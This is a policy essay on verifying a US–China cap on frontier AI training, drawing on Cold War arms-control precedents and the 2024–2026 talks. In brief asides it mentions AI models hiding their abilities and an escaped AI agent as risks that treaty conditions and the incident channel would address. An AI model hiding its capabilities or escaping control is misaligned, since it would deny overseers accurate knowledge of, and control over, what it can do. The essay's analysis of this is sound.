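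In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991. The following year Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to it. Russia agreed to further visits but never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s.

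Soviet officials seem to have believed that the United States was cheating too. American intelligence had used a double agent to feed them false reports about secret weapons work, and the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff later suggested this had encouraged the Soviet programme. Without inspections, American officials had no good way to prove they were complying.

Governments negotiated a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 to 2001, but the convention still has none. The Bush administration rejected the proposed system in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations while exposing American biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe almost exactly this trade-off, and in this case a democracy refused the inspections. That September, The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet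 germ bomb for defensive research, which some experts thought came close to breaking the convention.

The Soviet case also shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues expect even a carefully compartmentalised AI project to involve many people, any of whom might talk. The same was true of Biopreparat, yet about 15 years passed before a senior insider defected. A cap on frontier AI might require violations to be caught within months. However, a secret AI project may be easier to detect because it would need thousands of specialised chips, while a bioweapons laboratory could use much the same equipment as a vaccine plant.

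### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had some of the most intrusive inspections the superpowers had accepted until then. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but the missiles covered by the treaty travelled on trucks and could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors could have visited the most sensitive American factories.

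Coe and Vaynman describe how the negotiators got around this after 1985. The United States asked for permanent access to a single production site, and devised a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought it couldn't hide enough to matter. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, deciding that their generals opposed inspections largely to conceal waste and incompetence, which was embarrassing but did not threaten the country's security. Vaynman's 2026 book, which New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* summarises, argues more generally that leadership changes and other domestic upheavals can make arms control possible.

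Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah. As Scher and colleagues note, the inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but couldn't enter the factories.

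The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. American officials believe that Russia began testing a banned cruise missile in about 2008. Barack Obama's administration didn't accuse Russia publicly until July 2014, and Russia denied the charge. Donald Trump announced in February 2019 that the United States would leave the treaty. He also objected that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. The treaty ended that August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

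This supports the National Institute for Public Policy's complaint that Washington reacts slowly. It is weaker evidence that inspections fail, because Russia apparently broke the treaty after inspections had stopped. Even if they had continued, inspectors at Votkinsk might have missed the new missile, since a different company developed it. An AI treaty should continue inspections for as long as its limits are in force and give inspectors some way to visit undeclared sites.

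### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies, or knowingly support such theft. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014 and was preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit.

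The 2015 agreement between the United States and China on commercial hacking had no inspections, so outsiders had to judge compliance by looking for intrusions. The security company CrowdStrike reported attempts on several American technology and pharmaceutical companies within three weeks of the agreement. But FireEye, another security company, found that successful intrusions by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Much of the decline came before the agreement. FireEye thought that Xi Jinping's military reforms, the exposure of Chinese operations and American pressure had all contributed.

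By 2018 the US government was accusing China of breaking its promise. That December prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long campaign against technology companies and their service providers. Chinese officials denied the accusations. The two countries were by then in a trade war, so China had less to lose by angering Washington.

China probably did reduce commercial hacking for a while, probably in large part because of the threat of sanctions. But the numbers can't distinguish a real reduction from a shift to fewer, better-hidden attacks. Violations were also hard to prove because the agreement's wording required investigators to show that the hackers meant to help a company, and a stolen aircraft design can be useful to both an air force and a manufacturer. An AI treaty will be easier to check if it limits something inspectors can measure,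 regardless of its purpose.

### What inspectors could check in AI

Data centres are a difficult case for arms control. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or process intelligence. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that cooperation is hardest when inspectors can't easily distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then need to look closely at sites full of unrelated secrets.

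Still, large groups of chips are fairly easy to find. To enforce their cap of 10^24 operations, Scher and colleagues would require each government to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Authorities would start with the largest clusters. The table combines the paper's estimates with a simple calculation of electricity use, at 700 watts per chip.

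| Size of cluster (H100 chips) | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach the training limit | Deadline for registering it | Whether satellites help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Day 1 | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Day 100 | Not useful |
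| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 | Not useful |

A cluster of 1,000 chips is the most worrying size in the table. It uses less than a megawatt, as many ordinary commercial buildings do, and could finish a banned training run in under two weeks. Inspectors would depend on sales records, interviews and informers to find one. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. One per cent of the lower figure would be enough for such a cluster.

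Chip production is easier to follow because a few companies make the most advanced chips and the memory they need. Inspectors could record new chips at the factory and track them to a registered data centre. Under the plan, governments would submit their registers within 120 days and update them at least every 90 days. The plan also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips.

Under a proposal by Scher and colleagues, developers would have to hand over their code, data and an estimate of the computing power before starting any training run above 10^22 operations. Inspectors could then rerun parts of the work to check the results. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a related method, in which chips regularly save a record of the model during training so that inspectors can later check the developer's account. Scher and colleagues would also limit the speed of the connections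 between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

A later 2025 survey by Mauricio Baker and colleagues describes six fairly independent ways to check compliance with an AI agreement. They include security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually verify limits on large-scale AI, but engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the tools. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it will take two to five years to develop chip features that could withstand a government secretly trying to defeat them. Until then, they want inspectors on site or the chips switched off.

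### What would be hard to check

Research is much harder to monitor than hardware. According to the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If that continued for two years, a cluster of 16 chips, small enough to escape registration, could train a model as capable as today's 10^24-operation model in about 81 days instead of two years. After four years, it would need nine days. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes training more efficient, and to check compliance by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Intelligence agencies could easily miss five people with a new idea, though they would probably notice if hundreds disappeared into a secret project.

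It is also hard to tell what a finished model is doing. Scher and colleagues considered this manageable in August 2025, because models did not yet seem able to speed up AI research much. Companies now use them for a growing share of that research, so inspectors would have to watch how chips run existing models as well as whether they train new ones.

Military and intelligence sites are another gap. The plan allows more automated checks and less foreign access there, which makes it easier for governments to accept but also makes those sites the obvious place to hide a violation.

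The proposed treaty's rule on surprise inspections looks like a mistake. A government would have 24 hours to open a suspected site, and each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the executive council, at first just the United States and China, would have to approve each one by consensus, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. A council of two can't copy that rule exactly, but the treaty could give each country a fixed number of inspections that the other has no right to refuse.

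### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is a serious problem for this plan. An American inspector who reviewed a Chinese laboratory's training code would learn its best methods, and a Chinese inspector would learn even more if the American laboratory was ahead. Coe and Vaynman suggest, as one remedy, a neutral body that reports only whether a state is complying. The international technical body that Scher and colleagues propose couldn't keep one side's secrets from the other, because it would have to pass everything it receives to both Washington and Beijing. They want each country to be able to reach its own conclusions, and neither would readily rely on someone else's judgment for its security.

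Gathering chips into declared sites has a similar drawback, because a Chinese general might reasonably see the register of data centres as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that other countries could disable these sites if a government broke the agreement, and their text permits military strikes as a last resort.

The INF negotiators' solution may work here too. Inspectors could measure electricity, heat and network traffic from outside a building, and a sealed device inside could report only whether a training run had passed the limit. The two countries would have to design such devices together, or at least examine each other's, because neither would accept a sealed box from its rival. That may be awkward, because sharing complex technology can expose sensitive information. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on nuclear safety cooperation, which found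 that such sharing took close technical work and considerable trust for this reason. But by trying, the two governments would learn how much they can detect without giving up their secrets.

### How a treaty could fail inside China or the United States

A government can sign a treaty in good faith and still fail to control its own companies. China's AI regulators answer to the Communist Party and tend to enforce rules in bursts, when the leadership demands it. The leadership can restrain a powerful company quickly. In November 2020, financial authorities stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares two days before trading was due to start. But regulators who can act only when the leadership wants them to won't do much if it loses interest in the treaty.

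Local officials may also obstruct enforcement, because they gain from the investment and growth that a successful AI laboratory brings. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions and delayed enforcement to protect their factories. Enforcement improved once the central government sent its own inspection teams. Provincial officials could similarly warn a laboratory before a visit, or overlook a cluster of smuggled chips. A company could also split a large training run into pieces that each fall below the limit, and combine them later.

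China's civilian nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent. Its regulators aren't independent of the party either, but they have technical expertise and work with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A treaty could require the same for AI, with foreign inspectors who see the original records and central teams that bypass provincial authorities.

American companies would have different ways to resist, such as arguing in court that a ban on publishing research violates free speech, that an inspection without a warrant is an unreasonable search, or that the government must pay for chips it takes over. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the government would owe compensation if it seized chips. Their model for restricting AI research is the rule that makes even privately developed nuclear research secret by default, and they point out that no court has settled whether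 the government can enforce that rule.

American states can block compliance as well. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of Mexican prisoners whom police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused, and in 2008 the Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor his order bound the state. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August. Many states now offer tax breaks to attract data centres, so they have an interest in protecting those centres.

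American violations would probably be easier to discover than Chinese ones, because employees can talk to journalists and lawsuits produce documents. That would help Chinese officials learn of a violation but wouldn't necessarily stop one. If Congress wanted inspectors to reach an American site within 24 hours, it would have to name judges who could issue a warrant in that time and decide in advance who pays for any damage. China would need an equally specific law that let central inspectors enter a laboratory without the provincial government's permission.

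## Starting with an agreement between Washington and Beijing

Neither the United States nor China has passed a law that would let foreign inspectors into its AI laboratories. So far, their governments have agreed only to hold talks and to warn each other about incidents. But a cap on frontier training can't work without both countries, so they could agree on one first and then invite others to join. Two delegations can negotiate a text faster than 190 can, and a country with weaker laboratories has more reason to accept a limit that the two leading countries have already accepted. The drawback is that the whole agreement would then depend on a relationship that has broken down several times.

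### The talks from 2024 to 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained that China misused AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team and treated the talks as a specialised discussion of risk, while China's government seemed to value them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had valued talks on climate change. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports that the two governments agreed in August 2024 to arrange a second round.

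In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. But it covers only the final order, so a general could still rely on an AI system to detect an incoming attack or recommend a response. Donald Trump took office two months after the meeting, and the second round of talks never reached the agenda, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

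Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On the way home he told an interviewer that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, promised a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Researchers at Fudan University point out that this shifted the discussion from what the two governments might do to each other to criminals and terrorists, whom both fear. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet that covers aircraft, beef and poultry, does not mention AI. The only official announcement came from Beijing, where a Foreign Ministry spokesman said on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

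The talks became more concrete over the summer. On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) notes that Bessent didn't explain how this would work. Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit, which produced the dialogue and the incident channel. The two governments also said their armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders personally.

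Bessent set out what he wanted from the dialogue in a speech on 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) describes an hour-long, very friendly meeting between the presidents. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate AI exchange due in November.

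### What both governments have put in writing

The September agreement is the only one of 2026 that appears in official texts from both sides. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists it seventh of eight items. The next exchange is due "in" November according to the Chinese text and "by" November according to the American one. Neither text specifies who will take part or what counts as an incident.

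The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but the Chinese text kept "AI". After Shenzhen, Xinhua's Chinese-language report used the new term only when summarising Trump's remarks, and kept the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence when reporting Xi's. The difference in wording matters little for a hotline, but a treaty limiting "superintelligence" would need to specify whether the word means all AI or only systems far beyond human ability.

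| Subject | American record | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Official account of the meeting | Official account of the meeting |
| Holding a government dialogue (May 2026) | Remarks to the press, nothing in the fact sheet | Foreign Ministry statement |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits, and an incident channel (September 2026) | White House fact sheet | Foreign Ministry text |
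| Exchanging methods for testing models before release (November 2026) | Speech by Bessent | Not in the September text or the Shenzhen reports |
| Human involvement in major military action (November 2026) | Television interview with Bessent | Not in the Shenzhen reports |

The military understanding is the most important item in the table that rests on one side's account, and Bessent described it in more than one way. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These rules are very different, because if only major actions count, an army could let a group of drones choose its own targets in a small raid.

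Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked both countries, without mentioning armies, to ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent may well be right about what the presidents told each other, but a negotiator can't hold China to it until the Chinese government repeats it, as it did with the sentence on nuclear weapons in 2024.

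Chinese officials have made broader claims. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) quotes Foreign Minister Wang Yi as saying the leaders agreed in Washington to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Neither side's September text includes this commitment, and the two governments would probably disagree about what counts as misuse.

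### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it set conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 there, which is powerful but not the company's best chip. The US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would have to pass through the United States for testing. By the Beijing summit, Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, for up to 75,000 chips each. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so a buyer using all 75,000 chips could reach the training limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in about four hours.

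Nvidia had delivered none of these chips by late May. Trump said that China had chosen not to buy them because it wanted to develop its own. Researchers at Fudan University blame the American conditions, which they say made Chinese officials worry about tampering and hidden access. They also report that Chinese chips already made up more than 41% of shipments in China in 2025. Both explanations are plausible. In November, Bessent still described Chinese orders for the H200 as scarce, according to AsiaOne. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again and restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad.

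Chip controls both help and hinder an agreement. The United States could offer to relax them in return for limits it could check, but they also push China to build a separate supply of chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to count. And if Chinese officials suspect chips that have merely passed through an American testing site, they will be at least as suspicious of chips with monitoring features designed by American engineers. The two governments would therefore have to make joint design of those features a condition of the deal rather than leave it for technicians to settle later.

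The American government would find it hard to explain why it still withheld chips from a partner that had accepted the same cap. It could answer that chips are also used to run finished models, including military ones. China could reply that a cap that leaves it short of chips restricts only China. The Fudan University researchers call chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity, which seems right insofar as shipments are much easier to check than intentions.

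### Distillation and suspicion

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains another model to imitate the answers. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Many companies distil their own large models into smaller ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors.

Before the Beijing summit, the White House issued a memorandum that accused foreign actors, mostly in China, of distilling American models in "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". On 8 September three US agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation "groundless". The two presidents announced their dialogue less than three weeks after the agencies published the accusation,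 so the dispute didn't prevent a modest agreement.

Distillation would cause more trouble for a cap on training. A distilled model can come close to a much more expensive one while needing little computing power to train, so a Chinese company could stay under the cap and still catch up with American models trained before it took effect. The United States would then see the cap as holding back its own companies but not their competitors. The two governments could also promise not to support distillation of each other's models, like their 2015 promise about commercial hacking. Compliance would be just as hard to judge, because a distiller's questions look much like an ordinary customer's.

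Each government also tends to see the other as the problem. When prominent Americans called for AI development to slow down in September, Trump dismissed fears for human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Chinese state media called the same warnings scaremongering to help the United States. After the Beijing summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell leading technology to a country that could copy it and overtake the United States. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China regards this zero-sum thinking as the main obstacle.

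An unrelated dispute could also halt the talks. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended its climate talks with the United States and cancelled several military meetings. If China treats the AI dialogue as part of good relations in general, as it seemed to in 2024, it may suspend that too. A trade dispute could also disrupt the dialogue, because Bessent and He also handle trade, and Ng reports that the countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The safest arrangement would be a written promise to keep the incident channel open when other talks stop.

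### The hotline and the incidents-at-sea agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. Diplomats signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. The memorandum's annex specified two teleprinter links, one by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the other by radio through Tangier. Each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader, and operators sent test messages around the clock.

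In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. American aircraft took off towards it, in an area where Soviet warships were operating. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were flying. The message worked because it was quick and Kosygin's staff answered the line.

The United States and China have had less success reaching each other in a crisis. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Better equipment wouldn't have helped either time. An AI channel needs a named office on each side that must answer even when its government is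 angry, and regular tests would show whether both offices do.

The incidents-at-sea agreement went further because it limited what the two navies could do. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed and harassed each other, and in May 1967 Soviet ships twice bumped the destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in 1968. The navies did most of the negotiating rather than the diplomats, and they signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

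The 1972 agreement required captains to follow the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions. They could not aim guns or missiles at the other side's ships or shine searchlights at their bridges. Each navy had to announce dangerous exercises three to five days ahead. Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused, and the agreement left it out. Naval officers met every year to review complaints in private. By most accounts, serious incidents fell from about 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 within a few years. Britain signed a similar agreement with the Soviet Union in 1986, and other NATO members followed.

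The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a good model for the next step after a hotline. Neither navy gave up a ship, and each could see for itself whether the other complied. For AI, the two governments could promise not to let their agents access the computers that control each other's nuclear weapons, power grids or hospitals, and have engineers review suspected violations every year. Attribution would be the weak point, because investigators may need months to trace an AI agent, whereas a captain knew whose ship had hit his. The American and Chinese armed forces agreed on similar rules in 2014, with less encouraging results. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023.

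### The test ban of 1963

The nuclear test ban is the closest precedent for two or three powers agreeing first and opening the result to all. National pauses came before it. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing, just after finishing a series of tests. The United States and Britain promised to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks in Geneva began. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs in early November, and then all three stopped.

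The pause lasted nearly three years without a treaty. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, after preparations that American intelligence had missed, and two months later it exploded the largest bomb ever built. American scientists were much less ready, and although the United States resumed underground tests within weeks, it needed until April 1962 to restart a full series in the atmosphere. American officials concluded that a country that pauses testing should stay prepared to resume it.

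Meanwhile the negotiators in Geneva could not agree on inspections. Earthquakes can resemble underground nuclear explosions, so the United States wanted at least seven visits a year to suspicious sites, and Khrushchev offered two or three. In June 1963 John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Khrushchev then dropped underground tests from the talks. That removed the dispute over inspections, because instruments outside a country can detect tests in the air, in space and under water. Negotiators from the three countries met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the text in ten days. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

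The treaty opened to every state on 8 August, and more than 100 signed within months. States could sign in Washington, London or Moscow, so East Germany could sign in Moscow and Taiwan in Washington, although many other signatories recognised neither. China and France refused to sign. China's government called the treaty a fraud, tested its first bomb in October 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

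The 1963 test ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout. It didn't slow the arms race, since the Soviet Union and the United States both carried out more tests after the ban than before, all of them underground. A first US–China agreement on AI could likewise limit only the training runs that each country can detect from outside, which are those in very large data centres that satellites can see. Negotiators could finish such a text fairly quickly, but they should expect developers to respond as the bomb designers did, by putting more effort into whatever the treaty left alone. AI developers would turn to smaller clusters and better algorithms. The limit would give the two governments some time, and it would help most if they used that time to develop checks on what the treaty leaves out.

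### A council led by two powers

Scher and colleagues have drafted the most complete text for a US–China agreement to limit AI. An executive council led by the two countries would make the main decisions by consensus. Under it, a technical body would do the daily work of tracking chips, checking how data centres use them, reviewing restricted research and combining intelligence from members. Other countries that joined would accept the same limits. People could keep using today's AI applications, but developers could not train more powerful models until the members judged that they could do so without risking catastrophe.

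The 1963 test ban also gave its founders control over later changes, though weaker control. Amending it required the votes of a majority of all the parties, including those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union.

The two governments could reduce the risk of a deadlocked council by agreeing in advance on some automatic changes. For example, the treaty could lower the training limit by a set amount each year to offset better algorithms, unless both countries voted to leave the limit unchanged. A deadlock would then lower the limit rather than let better algorithms weaken it.

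Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to discuss risks. Under the draft, they would have to halt the main line of work in their most valuable industry and let each other verify that they had done so. The draft is therefore more useful as a source of clauses than as an opening offer.

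### Relaxing the limits, and leaving

Finke's more modest cap would last for a fixed period, and the treaty would need to specify what happens if the new organisation can't agree by the deadline on the conditions for raising it. A country that expects to win a race has an incentive to delay agreement if the cap then lapses, while a country that is behind can hold its rival back by delaying if the cap continues. A short extension, perhaps six months, followed by expiry would put some pressure on both. The conditions should be things the two countries can measure, such as whether laboratories can reliably detect a model that is hiding its abilities.

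Rules for leaving are harder to design because members may have good reasons to leave quickly. Finke bases the four-month notice period on how fast an outsider could build a frontier data centre, and xAI says it built its first Colossus cluster in Memphis in 122 days.

Suppose an outsider builds a data centre in four months and then trains a model above the cap in three (an invented figure), so that it has its model after seven months. The members already have data centres and need only the three months of training. If they detect the construction on the first day and immediately give four months' notice, they finish level with the outsider. If they detect it two months late, they finish two months behind. If they had to give a year's notice, they would finish eight months behind even if they detected the construction on the first day.

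In this example, four months is the longest notice period that protects the members, and only if they monitor outsiders almost perfectly. The 1963 test ban required three months' notice, which would leave one month for detection.

A short notice period also gives China little warning if an American president changes course, so the treaty could have separate rules for responding to an outsider and for leaving. If an outsider built a data centre above a stated size, the members could suspend the cap together within weeks. A member that wanted to leave for any other reason would have to give a year's notice and accept inspections until the day it left. China might refuse a joint suspension if the outsider were a friendly country, so members should have the right to suspend the cap without a vote once the data centre is measured to be above the stated size.

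The text should also specify what happens when a government gives notice that it will leave and then retracts that notice. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, but suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day.

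### Excluded states and the charge of a cartel

Giving other countries a formal right to join later doesn't fully answer the complaint that two governments would be deciding how much danger everyone else faces. In January 1991, many parties to the 1963 test ban met in New York to try to extend it to underground tests, as its amendment clause allowed. The conference failed because the United States opposed the change and could veto it alone. A US–China treaty with a permanent council of two would give other members even less influence.

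The council could soften this by adding elected members after a few years, like those on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and by publishing its reasons for changing a limit. American allies would want to be consulted from the start, because Trump and Xi could trade away something that Japan or the Netherlands depends on. Both countries have some leverage, because the American government will need help from their suppliers to enforce any limit on chips.

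The cartel objection is that the agreement would work like a business cartel, in which the largest producers agree to restrict output and keep newcomers out. The Scher draft would let existing applications stay in use, although the leading models behind them took far more computing power to train than it would allow in future. OpenAI or Alibaba could go on selling such a model, while a new company in India or France could not legally train an equal one. The established companies would also save the cost of developing successors, but their investors would lose the much larger profits they expect from those successors, so the companies probably wouldn't see the agreement as a benefit. India's complaint would still be justified. The members could address it by requiring companies with models above the cap to offer access to them abroad at regulated prices, and by letting newcomers rent computing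 power for everything the treaty permits.

If the United States and China limited only other countries, critics would be right to call their agreement a cartel. Outsiders should judge an agreement mainly by how much the two powers themselves give up.

### Whether a channel leads to limits

There is some historical support for the view that the incident channel won't lead to limits on AI, and that governments would have to negotiate those separately. The hotline and the test ban came within weeks of each other in 1963, but both followed from the Cuban crisis, and the hotline didn't produce the ban. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on nuclear missiles nine years later, on 26 May 1972. They had signed the incidents-at-sea agreement the day before, but the missile limits came from two and a half years of separate negotiations.

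Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that an alert system would be easy to achieve but would change little about the competition. He also noted that it leaves out companies, which will usually be the first to know about an incident. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, was more hopeful, arguing that such a system only requires the two sides to admit that they share some vulnerabilities, and that agreed contacts and categories of incident would help them establish facts early in a crisis.

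Both are probably right. The channel won't restrain anyone, but working out its details would make the two governments define what counts as an incident and find officials who can assess one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that combines the technical skill to test models, authority over national security and access to its top leaders. On the American side, the Treasury has led the talks but does not test models, so a warning about an escaped AI agent could reach a trade negotiator who isn't qualified to assess it.

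Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trump's government has asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan notes, so any progress will probably come from the two presidents' meeting. They will also have tariffs and the expiring trade truce to discuss, but a single page on AI would still be useful if it named the two offices that will answer the incident channel and set a date for the first test. They could also put Bessent's sentence about military action into a text that both governments publish. China's government would lose nothing by confirming that rule if it already agreed to it in Shenzhen.

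## Dealing with Russia and other states that block or stay out

If the United States and China agreed to cap frontier training, Russia would probably be outside the agreement at first. This would do little harm, because Russia has very little of the computing power the cap would limit. But Russia can damage other kinds of AI agreement, and its ability to do so depends little on how good its models are.

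### What makes Russia different from China

Russia is a permanent member of the UN Security Council, so it can veto measures to enforce an agreement whether or not it has joined. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that had monitored sanctions on North Korea since 2009. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. The United States, Japan, South Korea and eight other countries then set up their own monitoring team, which can publish findings but has no UN mandate. If an AI treaty relied on the Council to deal with violations, Russia could protect a friendly government that was hiding a large cluster of chips. China has the same veto, but it would have negotiated the treaty and have its own reasons to enforce it.

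Russia also has more than 5,000 nuclear warheads, so nobody could credibly threaten to strike a data centre near Moscow, even though the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose permits military strikes on data centres as a last resort. If Russia started building large clusters, the treaty's members would have to rely on denying it chips.

Finally, Russia is fighting a war in which drones are becoming more autonomous. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both armies want drones that can finish an attack without that link. Activists say drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A ban on autonomous weapons would require Russia to give up something it is using or expects to use soon, while most of the governments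 that support a ban would give up much less.

### The talks in Geneva since 2014

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has five protocols on particular weapons, and its parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Under its consensus rule, the chair proposes a decision and declares it adopted if no delegation objects. Nobody votes, so a government that dislikes a text can stay silent if it expects another government to object.

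The rule doesn't always prevent a ban. In 1995 the parties prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, but armies didn't yet depend on those lasers, and they expect autonomous weapons to be far more useful.

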